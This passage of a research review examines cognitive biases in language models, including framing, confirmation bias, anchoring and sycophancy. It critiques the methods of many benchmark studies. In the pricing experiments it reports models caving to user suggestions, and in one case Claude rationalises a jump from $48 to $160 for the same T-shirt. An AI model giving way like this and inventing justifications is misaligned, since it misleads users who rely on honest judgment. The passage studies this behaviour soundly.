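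Wang and Zhang suggest that instruction tuning and RLHF may make models cautious when a prompt stresses personal risk. They call the study observational because the model families differ in training data and architecture as well as in alignment methods. Reasoning may also affect the answers. In an exploratory comparison of responses to Scenario B, models chose option B in 81 percent of responses without visible reasoning and 25 percent of those with it. The two groups of responses may come from different models, so reasoning may not have caused the difference.

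Some researchers give up strict equivalence to study more natural text. Lior, Naccache and Stanovsky (2025), in *Comparing the Framing Effect in Humans and LLMs on Naturally Occurring Texts*, took 1,000 sentences with a clear positive or negative sentiment from Amazon reviews. They used GPT-4 to add a clause with the opposite sentiment to each sentence, then asked five people and eleven models whether the result was positive or negative overall. They give the example of a person who won the highest prize but lost all their friends on the way.

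The models' judgments tended to follow the people's. The correlation was lowest for GPT-3.5, at 0.52, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none, and it was 0.57 for GPT-4o and 0.61 for GPT-5-mini. Only the models could answer "neutral", which may have lowered the correlations. For the people and every model except GPT-4o, a hopeful clause changed the verdict on a negative sentence more often than a complaint changed the verdict on a positive one.

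When GPT-5-mini disagreed with all five people, it often gave more weight to a late complaint. People read "I love it! But it's too expensive" as positive, and the model did not. But losing one's friends and a high price are both new facts that a reader should respond to. The study therefore shows that models weigh mixed evidence somewhat as people do, not that they change their answers when the evidence stays the same.

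### When the question has a right answer

Preferences and hints from the user matter less when the question is arithmetic. Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi (2025) wrote 300 comparisons between two people for *More or Less Wrong*. In one, Person A cleans for 8 hours on Monday, half as long on Wednesday and twice as long on Saturday. Person B also cleans for 8 hours on Monday, but twice as long on Wednesday and half as long on Saturday. Both total 28 hours. The model must say whether Person B's total is less than, more than or equal to Person A's. Some prompts word the question neutrally, and others include "more", "less" or "equal" in it.

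Shafiei and colleagues count errors by direction. For the answer "less", they take all the problems where "less" is wrong and compute the share on which the model gives that answer anyway:

DirErr(less) = (problems wrongly answered "less") / (problems where "less" is wrong)

A framing effect should increase the errors that match the word in the question and reduce the others, whereas a rewording that only makes a model less accurate should increase errors of every kind. The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini when it answers in one word and the question is at the start of the prompt.

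| Wording of the question | Wrongly answers "less" (%) | Wrongly answers "more" (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 35 | 63 |
| Contains "less" | 92 | 6 |
| Contains "more" | 25 | 74 |

This is close to the ideal pattern, but Claude Sonnet 3.7, the stronger model, doesn't show it. Its rate of wrong "less" answers rose from 16 percent under the neutral wording to 34 percent when the question contained "less" and 35 percent when it contained "more". Its wrong "more" answers fell slightly in both cases. For these two words, Sonnet's errors look like general sensitivity to wording, although "equal" did shift its answers in the expected direction.

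Some of the errors may also come from misunderstanding what the label describes. When Shafiei and colleagues read answers that included reasoning in a fixed format, they found that models often did the sum correctly and then described the result with the word from the prompt. A model that works out that Person A spends less than Person B and answers "less" is marked wrong, because the label is supposed to describe Person B. The same confusion could affect one-word answers, which show no reasoning. Other prompts replaced the question's wording with a hint, such as a remark that Person A often spends more. These had even stronger effects in GPT-4o-mini, but a remark about someone's habits adds information, even if it is irrelevant.

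When the models could reason freely before answering, most of the directional error rates fell below 30 percent, and the words in the question had much less influence. All of these models date from May 2025 or earlier, and forcing them to answer in one word puts them at a disadvantage on a sum that takes a few steps.

Average accuracy can conceal this kind of inconsistency. Suppose a model is right 70 percent of the time on each of four wordings of a question, and its errors on the four are independent. The chance that it gets all four right is

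0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.24

so only 24 percent of the items survive every rewording, although the average is still 70 percent. Independence is an assumption, and the same average is compatible with very different results. If the model fails on the same 30 percent of items every time, 70 percent survive. If its failures fall on different items for each wording, possibly none do.

*Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) measured both figures on nine open models with up to 70 billion parameters. In one of its texts, a person who wants to file a small claim against a national chain asks whom to name as the defendant. Experts classed this as a question about courts. The models had to say, for example, whether it was a courts question, whether it was a consumer question, and whether it was correct that it was *not* a courts question. Other versions added a premise that drew attention to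 one detail of the text. The yes-or-no part of the benchmark has about 63 versions per text.

On the yes-or-no questions, the models were right between 52 and 61 percent of the time, and no model got every version right for even one text. A model that always answered "yes" would have similar results, since it would be right half the time and would never get every version of a text right. Most of the nine models did lean toward "yes", though the two Phi models were partial exceptions. Even a model that was right 99 percent of the time, with independent errors, would get all 63 versions right for only about half the texts.

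Part of the score also depends on a debatable reading of the question. One version asks whether the small-claims text is a courts question "based on" the writer's dissatisfaction with a closed store. The benchmark's correct answer is no, because that detail doesn't support the classification, so a model that answers yes because the text *is* about courts is marked wrong. The questions in this set therefore share the same facts but aren't always equivalent.

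The multiple-choice questions are a better test, since random guessing scores only 25 percent on them. The models answered correctly 70 to 90 percent of the time when a question named the right option, compared with 55 to 62 percent when it named no option and 48 to 62 percent when it named a wrong one. The answers shifted toward the named option, as a framing effect predicts, though two models did slightly better with a wrong option named than with none.

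Errors in the multiple-choice part were far from independent. Llama 3.1 70B answered correctly on every version that names a wrong option for 51.5 percent of texts. If its errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 1.5 percent. Most of its errors were therefore on texts that it often got wrong under many wordings, and the multiplication in the example above would badly understate its consistency.

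Models still answer inconsistently when the versions add no premise. Kim and colleagues tested models on twelve multiple-choice versions of each text, which differed only in their phrasing and in the option they named. Llama 3.1 70B answered 62.6 percent of these questions correctly and got all twelve right for 46.4 percent of the texts. Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, answered 44.4 percent correctly and got all twelve right for 4.8 percent. These figures are for open models answering directly, without chain of thought. The larger models in each family were generally more consistent when a question named a wrong option.

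## Do models look for evidence that they are wrong?

Papers on language models apply the term "confirmation bias" to at least three behaviours. A model may test a guess only with cases that fit it, as most of Wason's students did. It may write reasoning that supports an answer it was already likely to give. Or it may adopt a view that the user suggests. *Confirmation Bias in Generative AI Chatbots* (Du, 2025) uses the term in this third sense, for chatbots that accept the premise of a loaded question.

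These usages apply "confirmation bias" both to a model that keeps its first answer despite good evidence against it and to a model that drops its answer as soon as the user objects. A remedy for one could make the other worse. Sycophancy is a better name for giving way to the user, and the evidence for each behaviour needs to be assessed separately.

### Testing a guess

*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) turns Wason's task into a game for language models. Each game starts with three numbers that fit a hidden rule. In each of 45 rounds, the model guesses the rule, proposes a new triple, and learns whether that triple fits. It gets no feedback on its guesses.

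Every starting triple fits several rules. For example, 97, 67, 37 fits "all prime numbers", "non-increasing", "all positive" and "contains a prime", and each is the hidden rule in a different game. The test set has 80 games, made from four groups of four rules with five starting triples per group.

A test is compatible if the proposed triple fits the model's current guess, and incompatible if it doesn't. To classify the tests, Jhaveri and colleagues had another language model translate each guess into a short program, then ran the program on the triple. They then calculated the I:C ratio, which is the number of incompatible tests divided by the number of compatible ones, counting only tests up to the first correct guess. Wason used the same ratio for his students.

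A game that starts from 2, 4, 6 shows what each kind of test can achieve. Suppose the hidden rule is "increasing order" and the player guesses "up by two each time". The table shows what four possible rules predict for four tests, with the answer the player gets in the last column.

| Test | Up by two | Rising in equal steps | All even | Increasing | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 10, 12 | fits | fits | fits | fits | yes |
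| 21, 23, 25 | fits | fits | doesn't fit | fits | yes |
| 5, 10, 15 | doesn't fit | fits | doesn't fit | fits | yes |
| 2, 4, 7 | doesn't fit | doesn't fit | doesn't fit | fits | yes |

The first test eliminates nothing, because the answer would be yes under all four rules. The second eliminates "all even", so a compatible test can still rule out an alternative to the player's guess. But neither test could have refuted the guess itself, because every triple that goes up by two is also in increasing order. The third and fourth tests are incompatible with the guess, and either one refutes it.

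Jhaveri and colleagues tested eight models but report them as eleven, because three played both with and without a chain of thought. The table gives the share of games in which each of the eleven found the rule, first with a plain prompt and then with an instruction to consider opposites.

| Model | Rule found, plain prompt (%) | Rule found, opposites (%) | I:C, plain prompt | I:C, opposites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
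| *Without chain of thought* | | | | |
| Qwen3-8B | 6 | 6 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-14B | 23 | 29 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33 | 36 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 21 | 38 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 11 | 16 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| *With chain of thought* | | | | |
| Qwen3-8B | 21 | 36 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-14B | 34 | 48 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-32B | 41 | 61 | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 35 | 46 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
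| QwQ-32B | 50 | 59 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73 | 78 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

With the plain prompt, all the ratios are below 1, so every model mostly proposed triples that fitted its guess. At the lowest ratio, 0.14, about one test in eight did not fit the model's guess. Models with higher ratios tended to find the rule more often, both among those that used a chain of thought and among those that didn't.

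This link is less clear in the three Qwen3 models, which found more rules with a chain of thought even though their ratios fell sharply, from 0.50 to 0.14 in the largest. Something other than more frequent tests against the guess must have helped them. A model without a chain of thought may also sometimes propose a triple that breaks its own guess by mistake, which would raise the ratio without any attempt at refutation.

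### Two instructions borrowed from psychology

The Think-in-Opposites instruction comes from research on people. It tells the model to pick one feature of the example, construct a triple that is opposite in that respect, and check whether the new triple still fits. The Dual-Goal instruction presents the task as a search for two rules. Triples that fit the hidden rule are called DAX and the rest MED, and the model has to state a rule for each. A triple that doesn't fit the hidden rule is therefore an example of the MED rule instead of a failure.

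Jhaveri and colleagues report that such instructions raised the average rate of discovery from 42 to 56 percent. These figures match only the six runs with a chain of thought, where the average rose from 42 percent with the plain prompt to 55 with Think-in-Opposites and 57 with Dual-Goal. In the five runs without a chain of thought, the average rose from 19 to 25 percent with Think-in-Opposites but fell to 13 with Dual-Goal. Over all eleven runs, the rate rose from about 32 to 39 percent, averaged across the two instructions.

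It is also uncertain whether the instructions work by reducing confirmation bias. Think-in-Opposites tells the model to test triples that contradict its current idea, so a higher I:C ratio may just show that the model followed the instruction. The rise in discovery is more informative, but it doesn't always come with a higher ratio. QwQ-32B found 59 percent of the rules instead of 50, while its ratio rose only from 0.36 to 0.37. Some models also wrote more, and the extra reasoning may have helped by itself. Qwen3-8B's output per turn grew by more than half under Think-in-Opposites, but QwQ-32B's shrank, so length can't be the whole explanation.

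Jhaveri and colleagues then tried to make the behaviour permanent through distillation. They recorded the tests that Qwen3 models proposed under Think-in-Opposites, along with the reasoning, and trained models to produce the same output after the plain prompt. The training set had 72,000 turns, including some from games that the model never solved, and the training games used different rules from the test games. A model trained on its own recorded turns performed almost as well without the instruction as it had with it. Training the 8-billion-parameter model on the 32-billion-parameter model's turns produced the largest gain, almost tripling the smaller model's success rate.

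Some of the improvement carried over to a different game. In the Blicket test, which developmental psychologists designed for children, a machine lights up when certain objects are on it. The player has to work out which objects matter and whether any one of them is enough or all are required. The version for models adds a third rule, exclusive or. Models trained only on number triples did better at this than the original models, though not as well as models given the Think-in-Opposites instruction for the Blicket test itself.

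The distilled models were also better at correcting their mistakes in competition mathematics. A model that gave a wrong answer was told so and could try again up to five times. After all attempts, the distilled 8-billion-parameter model had solved 60 percent of the problems from AIME 2025, an American contest, compared with 33 percent for the original. On a harder set, Beyond AIME, it solved 40 percent, compared with 30 percent for the original. The 32-billion-parameter model's gains were small and not statistically significant.

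In the mathematics test, the prompt supplies the evidence against the model's answer, so the model doesn't need to look for it. The result shows that the model tries something else more readily, which is related to falsification but easier. The transfer tests also compared the distilled models only with untrained ones. Comparing them with a model trained on the same games without the opposites instruction would show how much of the gain came from considering opposites and how much from practice at revising guesses.

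### When a compatible test is the right one

Klayman and Ha's objection to Wason, that compatible tests can also refute a guess, applies to the I:C ratio as well. Suppose there are 1,000 possible cases. The guess covers 100 of them, the true rule also covers 100, and 60 cases are in both. The chances that a randomly chosen test refutes the guess are then

compatible test: 40 / 100 = 40%

incompatible test: 40 / 900 ≈ 4%

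A compatible test uses one of the 100 cases that fit the guess, and refutes the guess if that case is among the 40 wrongly included. An incompatible test uses one of the other 900 cases, and refutes the guess if that case is among the 40 wrongly left out. Compatible tests are therefore about nine times as efficient in this example, because the rule and the guess cover similarly small parts of the possibilities. For the same reason, a doctor who suspects a rare disease does better to test patients with the suspected cause than everyone else.

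Wason's game reverses this result because every triple that fits the guess also fits the true rule. Jhaveri and colleagues built their games with whole numbers from −99 to 100, which form eight million triples. About 1.3 million of these are in increasing order, and 196 go up by two each time. A compatible test of "up by two" can never refute it, while a random incompatible test does so about 16 percent of the time. The other incompatible tests get a "no", as the guess predicts. A better way to choose incompatible tests is to change one feature and keep the rest, as in 2, 4, 7.

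Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge Klayman and Ha's point but keep Wason's measure because their hidden rules are generally broad. Some are narrow, though. If the hidden rule is "all prime numbers" and the model guesses "all positive", only a compatible test such as 8, 6, 4 can refute the guess, because any triple with a negative number gets a "no" under both rules.

An example game in the paper shows the same problem. The hidden rule is "all even", and the model guesses that the second and third numbers are equal. It tests 2, 4, 4 and then 4, 6, 6, gets a yes both times, and keeps its guess. Testing 1, 3, 3 would have refuted the guess, even though those numbers also fit it. The model's mistake was to test only even numbers, which the I:C ratio doesn't measure. A low ratio is therefore good evidence of poor testing only when the guess is narrower than the rule. Instructions to vary their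 tests helped most of the models find more rules, which is better evidence that they test badly.

### Reasoning towards a favoured answer

A model can also favour an answer before it has written any reasoning. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured this preference by asking multiple-choice questions without a chain of thought and recording the probability of each option. They summarised the probabilities by their entropy, scaled to run from 0 to 1:

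entropy = −(1 / log n) · Σ P(option) · log P(option)

where n is the number of options. With five options, equal probabilities of 0.2 give an entropy of 1. If one option has 0.96 and the others have 0.01 each, the entropy is about 0.14. Wan and colleagues treat low entropy as a strong belief, although it shows only that the model concentrates its probability on one answer.

They then split chain of thought into two steps. The model first writes reasoning R in response to a question Q, and then chooses an answer A in light of both:

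P(A, R | Q) = P(R | Q) · P(A | Q, R)

A model's prior preference for one answer could make its reasoning one-sided, or make it choose that answer even when its reasoning supports another. To separate these effects, Wan and colleagues had four other language models vote on which answer each piece of reasoning supported.

Most of the analysis concerns Mistral-7B on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions. When the model's initial preference was strong, its reasoning was shorter, did less to reject the alternatives, and was more likely to support the original answer. Reasoning also tended not to change whether the model was right or wrong. In the second step, features such as an explicit conclusion were less closely related to how much the reasoning contributed to the answer.

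These correlations could arise without confirmation bias, because easy questions need only short answers and a model that can already answer correctly need not discuss the alternatives at length. In a more direct test, Wan and colleagues gave each model reasoning written by another model. They selected questions on which this reasoning contained enough information to support an answer other than the one the reader model initially preferred. When Mistral-7B read reasoning by OLMo2-7B on CommonsenseQA, it adopted the supported answer 51 percent of the time if its initial preference was strong and 83 percent if it was weak. With the roles reversed, the figures were 50 and 78 percent. The same pattern appeared on questions about social situations.

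But a strong belief should be harder to overturn than a weak one. Suppose an argument makes answer B four times as likely relative to answer A. A reader who started at 60 percent for A should now favour B, at about 73 percent, while a reader who started at 95 percent for A should still favour A, at about 83 percent. Both would have weighed the argument correctly. To show bias, an experiment would also need to establish how reliable the argument was and whether the model's initial confidence was justified. In this study, "sufficient" reasoning means reasoning that supports an answer, whether or not the answer is correct.

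Wan and colleagues also use models' prior beliefs to explain why a chain of thought helps more with some tasks than others. With a chain of thought, Mistral-7B's accuracy fell from 71 to 69 percent on CommonsenseQA but rose from 22 to 34 percent on algebra problems, where a preference formed in advance presumably has less influence. On StrategyQA, whose questions require several facts, its gain was larger when the prompt supplied the facts. OLMo2-7B fits this account less well. It gained 14 percentage points on CommonsenseQA, and its gain on StrategyQA was slightly smaller with the facts than without them. Wan and colleagues attribute such exceptions to differences in how strongly the models favour their initial answers.

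The study covers only three models, each with seven or eight billion parameters, answering multiple-choice questions in a single pass of reasoning. Current reasoning models often propose an answer, check it and start again, so these results can't show whether longer reasoning corrects an early preference or reinforces it.

### Giving way to a suggestion

When a user proposes an answer, the preference for it comes from outside the model. In *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations*, Cohen and Hage-Youssef asked Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini to set the price of a premium T-shirt. The prompt gave the cost ($12), the target margin and the prices of competing products. When no price was suggested, Claude's median price was $65 and GPT's was $58. Other prompts added that someone, from an intern to the consulting firm McKinsey, had suggested a price. The study produced about 350,000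 recommendations in all.

When the suggestion came before the first answer, both models moved towards it, and GPT moved further at seven of the eight suggested prices. A suggestion of $78 raised Claude's mean by $6.41, and a suggestion of $70 raised GPT's by $11.42. These were the second-highest plausible prices tested for each model. Both models gave less weight to absurd suggestions. A price of $1,000 raised Claude's mean by 48 cents and GPT's by $5.55.

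The order reversed when the suggestion came after the model had answered. The user asked whether the model was sure and said that someone had suggested a different price. If the model did not adopt that price exactly, the user repeated the suggestion more forcefully, up to four more times.

| Suggested price (Claude / GPT) | Claude adopts after one challenge (%) | Claude adopts after up to five (%) | GPT adopts after one challenge (%) | GPT adopts after up to five (%) |
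|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 / $10 | 0.0 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| $30 / $26 | 83.5 | 99.5 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| $52 / $47 | 99.6 | 100.0 | 25.9 | 68.9 |
| $65 / $58 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 65.6 | 93.1 |
| $78 / $70 | 97.5 | 100.0 | 32.1 | 68.1 |
| $100 / $90 | 63.6 | 99.3 | 0.8 | 10.7 |
| $160 / $160 | 12.6 | 83.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| $1,000 / $1,000 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

In one conversation, Claude first recommended $48 for a T-shirt, as a competitive price for premium basics. When the user mentioned that an intern had suggested $160, Claude changed its price to $160 and placed the T-shirt among luxury products, although the product's description had not changed. As in Wan and colleagues' account, the justification followed the conclusion, but here the conclusion came from the user.

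Some deference would be reasonable, since a colleague may know something the prompt leaves out. Claude seemed to allow for this when the suggestion came first. A suggestion of $52 lowered its mean price by $7.92 if it came from McKinsey and by $2.66 if it came from an intern. But after a challenge, the source made little difference to Claude, which is harder to defend as a use of evidence. GPT still distinguished between sources.

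The adoption rates probably exaggerate the contrast between the two models, because they count only exact matches. GPT often gives a price close to the suggested one without copying it. When the suggestion of $70 came first, only 7 percent of its answers matched exactly, but 85 percent were within $2. Each challenge also repeated the number and its source, so the experiment can't separate the effect of doubt from the effect of the suggestion. A bare "Are you sure?" might have changed the models' answers less. Cohen and Hage-Youssef also tried Gemini 3 Flash, but left it out of the main analysis because its answers were unstable and showed little systematic response to the suggestions. The results therefore describe two small commercial models and don't establish a general tendency.

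Earlier work measured the same kind of influence on questions with a right answer. Sun and Kok (2024), in *Investigating the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Prompts*, added sentences such as "I think the answer is (B), but I'm curious to hear what you think." On questions about whether a sports sentence was plausible, this lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy from 79.7 to 72.3 percent and GPT-4's from 82.0 to 81.3 percent. Mistral-7B's accuracy on financial questions fell from 74.6 to 51.9 percent. The size of the effect varied widely between these models, which are now several generations old. A change in accuracy measures the influence only indirectly, because it doesn't count how many answers switched to the suggested option.

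Sun and Kok tested whether a suggested answer changes attention inside two open models, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B. They measured attention from the last token of the prompt to every "A" and every "B" in the text, averaged over the attention heads in the final layer. They report that attention to the wrong option rose significantly when the prompt contained a bias. But a prompt that suggests "(B)" contains an extra "B" near the end, and the method adds up attention over every "B", so part of the rise may come from the extra token. The comparison shows that the model processes the suggestion, but not that attention to it causes the wrong answer.

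Training on human preferences may encourage this kind of sycophancy if raters reward agreement. The pricing results show that sycophancy also depends heavily on when the suggestion is made, since the model that moved less when the suggestion came first gave way more readily when it came later.

### Telling an agent what to expect

An expectation in the prompt doesn't always change the conclusion. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.7 to check claims from 180 published studies. The model worked as an agent, meaning it could write and run code over many steps. It received the paper, the data and one claim, and had to run its own statistical analysis and decide whether the data supported the claim.

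One version of the prompt told the agent to act as a supportive reviewer who expected the claim to hold up, and another told it to act as a skeptical reviewer who questioned the claim. The agent's conclusion matched the original study's in 82 percent of cases with the supportive prompt, 77 percent with the skeptical one and 80 percent with a neutral one. Holtdirk and colleagues found no clear evidence that the framing mattered. The differences go in the expected direction, so a small effect remains possible, but it would be much weaker than Claude Haiku's near-total adoption of plausible prices.

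Expectations can influence the answer less in this task, because the agent has to report a statistic that its code computed from real data, whereas a pricing strategist can defend many prices. Asking a model to be skeptical is also different from telling it that its answer is wrong. Finally, each recorded conclusion is the majority of five runs, so it would stay the same if the skeptical prompt changed the agent's answer in only two of them.

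All three versions also gave the agent the full paper, including the result it was supposed to check. That result could have influenced the agent more than the reviewer's attitude did. On the 82 studies that people had also reanalysed, the agent agreed with the original conclusion 95 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent for the human analysts. Its effect sizes correlated at 0.46 with the published ones but only 0.11 with the human analysts'. Holtdirk and colleagues caution that the people were free to choose their own methods, while the agent's instructions may have kept it closer to the paper's methods. Running the agent on only the data and the claim would show how much of its agreement depends on having read the published result.

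## Do the findings hold across models, prompts and repeated runs?

If a model raises its estimate after reading a high number, a researcher could check whether the result reproduces by rerunning the same prompts on the same model, writing new questions and wordings, trying other models, or comparing the shift with the one people show. An effect can pass one of these checks and fail the others. For example, a model that always gives its most probable answer will show the same effect each time a question is rerun, but may show no effect on a different question. An effect could also appear in every model but run in the opposite direction from the human one.

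### Thousands of scenarios, one template

Malberg and colleagues tested whether biases persist across scenarios and models. They ranked 188 known biases by how often management research mentions them and kept 30 from near the top. GPT-4o then helped write 200 scenarios, covering eight management jobs in each of 25 industries. It filled in the prompt templates five times for each bias and scenario, which produced 30,000 pairs of prompts. The researchers checked 300 pairs by hand and found flaws in three.

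Twenty models were tested, all from 2024 or earlier. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average score was 0.39 for anchoring and 0.41 for framing, while a control that picked options at random averaged about 0. Scores varied widely between models. For anchoring, Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.67, GPT-4o 0.60 and WizardLM-2 7B −0.05. GPT-4o scored 0.00 for confirmation bias.

However, each bias has only one pair of templates. In the 1,000 anchoring tests, different managers face the same question of whether they intend to allocate more than some percentage. The result therefore shows that the effect holds across scenarios, but not that it would hold if the anchor were presented differently. If a model treats the percentage as a hint, it can do so in all 1,000 tests.

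On average, the models showed two of the 30 biases strongly in the opposite direction from humans. One was status quo bias, the preference for leaving things as they are, where the models instead preferred change. Jhang points out that another group, using different prompts, found models that preferred the status quo, so even the direction of an effect can depend on the prompt.

### How two surveys reach opposite verdicts

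Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, varied the wording more. They worked with psychologists on 220 templates for eight biases, filled each in 25 ways, and wrote every resulting question at five levels of detail. Forty-five models produced almost 2.9 million responses. The share of biased answers, averaged over the eight biases, ranged from 17.8 percent for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3 percent for the smallest Qwen2.5 model. The table shows how much the share varies between biases.

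| Model | Anchoring (%) | Confirmation (%) | Framing (%) | All eight biases (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 27.9 | 2.8 | 5.9 | 17.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 21.4 | 0.8 | 19.0 | 17.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21.3 | 13.6 | 25.5 | 26.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 23.9 | 8.6 | 44.2 | 30.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 40.0 | 1.0 | 84.2 | 42.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 35.7 | 41.4 | 73.8 | 54.7 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 43.7 | 59.7 | 70.4 | 57.3 |

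These percentages show how often a model gives the answer that a biased person would give. Knipper and colleagues don't compare that with a control prompt that leaves out the number or the slanted wording, and a model that guesses will give the biased answer fairly often. In their framing example, one surgeon has an 11 percent mortality rate and another an 83 percent success rate, and choosing the second surgeon counts as bias. The first surgeon succeeds 89 percent of the time, so the second is worse. The question therefore tests whether a model converts one rate into the other, which is a different skill from treating equivalent descriptions alike.

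The effect of the scoring is clearest in Llama 3.2 1B. It ranks second from the bottom in this survey, yet Malberg and colleagues remark on how little bias it showed in theirs. It failed to choose an option in a third of their tests, and they suspect that its behaviour involves little reasoning. Nearly arbitrary answers look unbiased when the score measures a consistent shift, but biased when it counts bad answers.

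The same difference may explain why the surveys disagree about size. In the Qwen2.5 family, the share of biased answers fell from 57.3 percent at half a billion parameters to 30.6 percent at 32 billion, and stayed there at 72 billion. Malberg and colleagues found no clear relationship between bias and either size or general ability. A larger model gets more questions right, which lowers its score in one survey and needn't affect it in the other. (The headline figure for size in the newer survey, 39.5 percent, is hard to use. The paper gives it once as a share of cases and once as the size of a reduction.)

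More detailed prompts helped unevenly. The table gives the average share of biased answers over all 45 models at each level of detail.

| Level of detail | Anchoring (%) | Confirmation (%) | Framing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (least) | 38.9 | 13.0 | 52.7 |
| 2 | 35.1 | 10.4 | 49.1 |
| 3 | 37.5 | 12.6 | 43.9 |
| 4 | 37.9 | 12.1 | 46.2 |
| 5 (most) | 35.7 | 10.9 | 45.1 |

Anchoring and confirmation bias changed by less than four points, and framing by about nine. Overattribution, the habit of blaming people's character for what their situation caused, got worse with more detail, rising from 33.3 to 47.7 percent at level 3. It's also unclear how much of any improvement is due to the detail itself, because the prompts at levels 3 and 4 often tell the model to weigh each option and be objective, which is closer to an instruction against bias than to extra context.

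### Human effects that models fail to show

A model's susceptibility to bias can vary widely between tasks. GPT-4o's anchoring index was 0.94 when Yang asked it to count grammatical errors, but only 0.13 in *Anchoring Bias in Generative AI*, where five models set the launch price of a smartwatch. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3 Beta and Sonar were unaffected by the anchor in that study, but their answers never varied, so the repeated runs add nothing to a single answer about a single product. But Gemini 2.5 Pro changed about a third of its advice when the framing changed in Zhang and colleagues' study.

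*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) made a stricter comparison by giving the same battery of tasks to people and to models that imitate particular people. The prompt for each "digital twin" contains a person's earlier survey answers, and the model is meant to respond as that person would. Researchers hope to use such twins in place of human respondents. The battery included tests of 16 effects from the psychology of judgment, and the study compared the twins' results with those of the human participants rather than with textbook results.

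| Model | Human effects reproduced (of 16) |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 11 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 7 |
| DeepSeek V3-0324 | 7 |
| Qwen 2.5 Max | 6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 5 |

The twins' answers matched the people's with an accuracy of 68 to 72 percent, averaged over 17 tasks. Accuracy is a poor measure of whether the twins reproduce a bias, because a bias is a difference between the answers of two groups who saw different prompts, and a model can come close to most individual answers while missing that difference.

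Anchoring did not appear. The question was how many countries Africa has, and the models mostly recalled the answer. Qwen 2.5 Max gave the correct number, 54, in 99.95 percent of cases, Gemma 4 in 99.3 percent and gpt-oss-120b in 93 percent. Unlike the six models that Chandramouli and Gernand tested, none of the DeepSeek models showed a framing effect. They preferred the safe option about equally whether the prompt described gains or losses. Only DeepSeek V4-Flash showed myside bias, a tendency related to confirmation bias in which people judge evidence more favourably when it supports their own side.

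Some effects reversed, including the sunk-cost effect, which is people's tendency to keep paying for a failing project because they have already spent money on it. Every model except V4-Flash showed the opposite tendency. In another task, which rewards always betting on the likelier outcome, all the models did so, compared with 30 percent of the human participants. Zhang and Ma describe the models' answers as closer to the normative ones than people's are, and less varied. This doesn't show that the models are unbiased in general, because the battery consists of well-known problems whose correct answers have been published.

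### A preregistered test of late-2026 models

Jhang preregistered a study on October 22, 2026, publishing the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the main data so that nobody could choose the tests based on their results. Jhang mainly wanted to know whether a model judges better when it gives five weighted estimates instead of one. The study tested six configurations: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-8B, and Gemini 3.8 Flash at low and high reasoning effort. In the main round, each configuration answered 3,218 prompts, each in a fresh conversation. The prompts covered anchoring, hindsight, base rates, the judgment of joint events, and the influence of defaults and the status quo.

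The plan listed 20 hypotheses for each configuration. Jhang then used pilot data to remove tests that were unlikely to be informative, for example because a model already answered almost perfectly. This left 45 tests across five configurations, plus Qwen3-8B, which was kept for comparison without formal tests. For each test, Jhang set the smallest effect of interest in advance, such as 0.10 for the anchoring index or 5 percentage points for a probability. Jhang also tightened the significance threshold to account for the number of related tests.

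Twelve of Jhang's 45 tests were significant at first. One lost significance when Jhang replaced a missing answer with the least favourable value, which left 11 effects with a confirmed direction. For ten of these, the estimate was below the smallest effect of interest.

The remaining effect was in gpt-oss-120b. The prompt stated that something had happened and then asked how likely it was, so the right answer was 100 percent. When the model gave five weighted estimates, the supposed remedy, its answers fell about 10.7 points further short of 100 than when it gave one. Jhang calls the shortfall "post-outcome confirmation error", but it is unrelated to confirmation bias. Many of the 45 tests compare response formats like this, so "11 of 45" is not the share of human biases that the models reproduced.

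Only three of the tests concerned anchoring, and none was significant. The table gives the index for all six configurations, first with the random number and then with the same number attributed to a reliable source. The last column is the sum of the index for the random number and Jhang's estimate of the difference between the two sources.

| Configuration | Index, random number | 95% interval | Index, reliable source |
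|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.03 | −0.16 to 0.09 | 0.43 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.02 | −0.07 to 0.10 | 0.49 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | 0.04 | −0.05 to 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 0.03 | 0.01 to 0.07 | 0.01 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.04 | −0.94 to 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.95 | −0.23 to 2.23 | −0.37 |

In the first two rows, the answers from GPT-6.1 Sol and Sonnet 5.5 hardly moved after a random number, but moved almost halfway towards the same number when it came from a reliable source. If the models were only repeating stored answers, their answers would not have moved in either case. So both models seem to have taken the source into account on at least some questions, which is reasonable. This comparison was not among the 45 formal tests, and it needs its own preregistered test.

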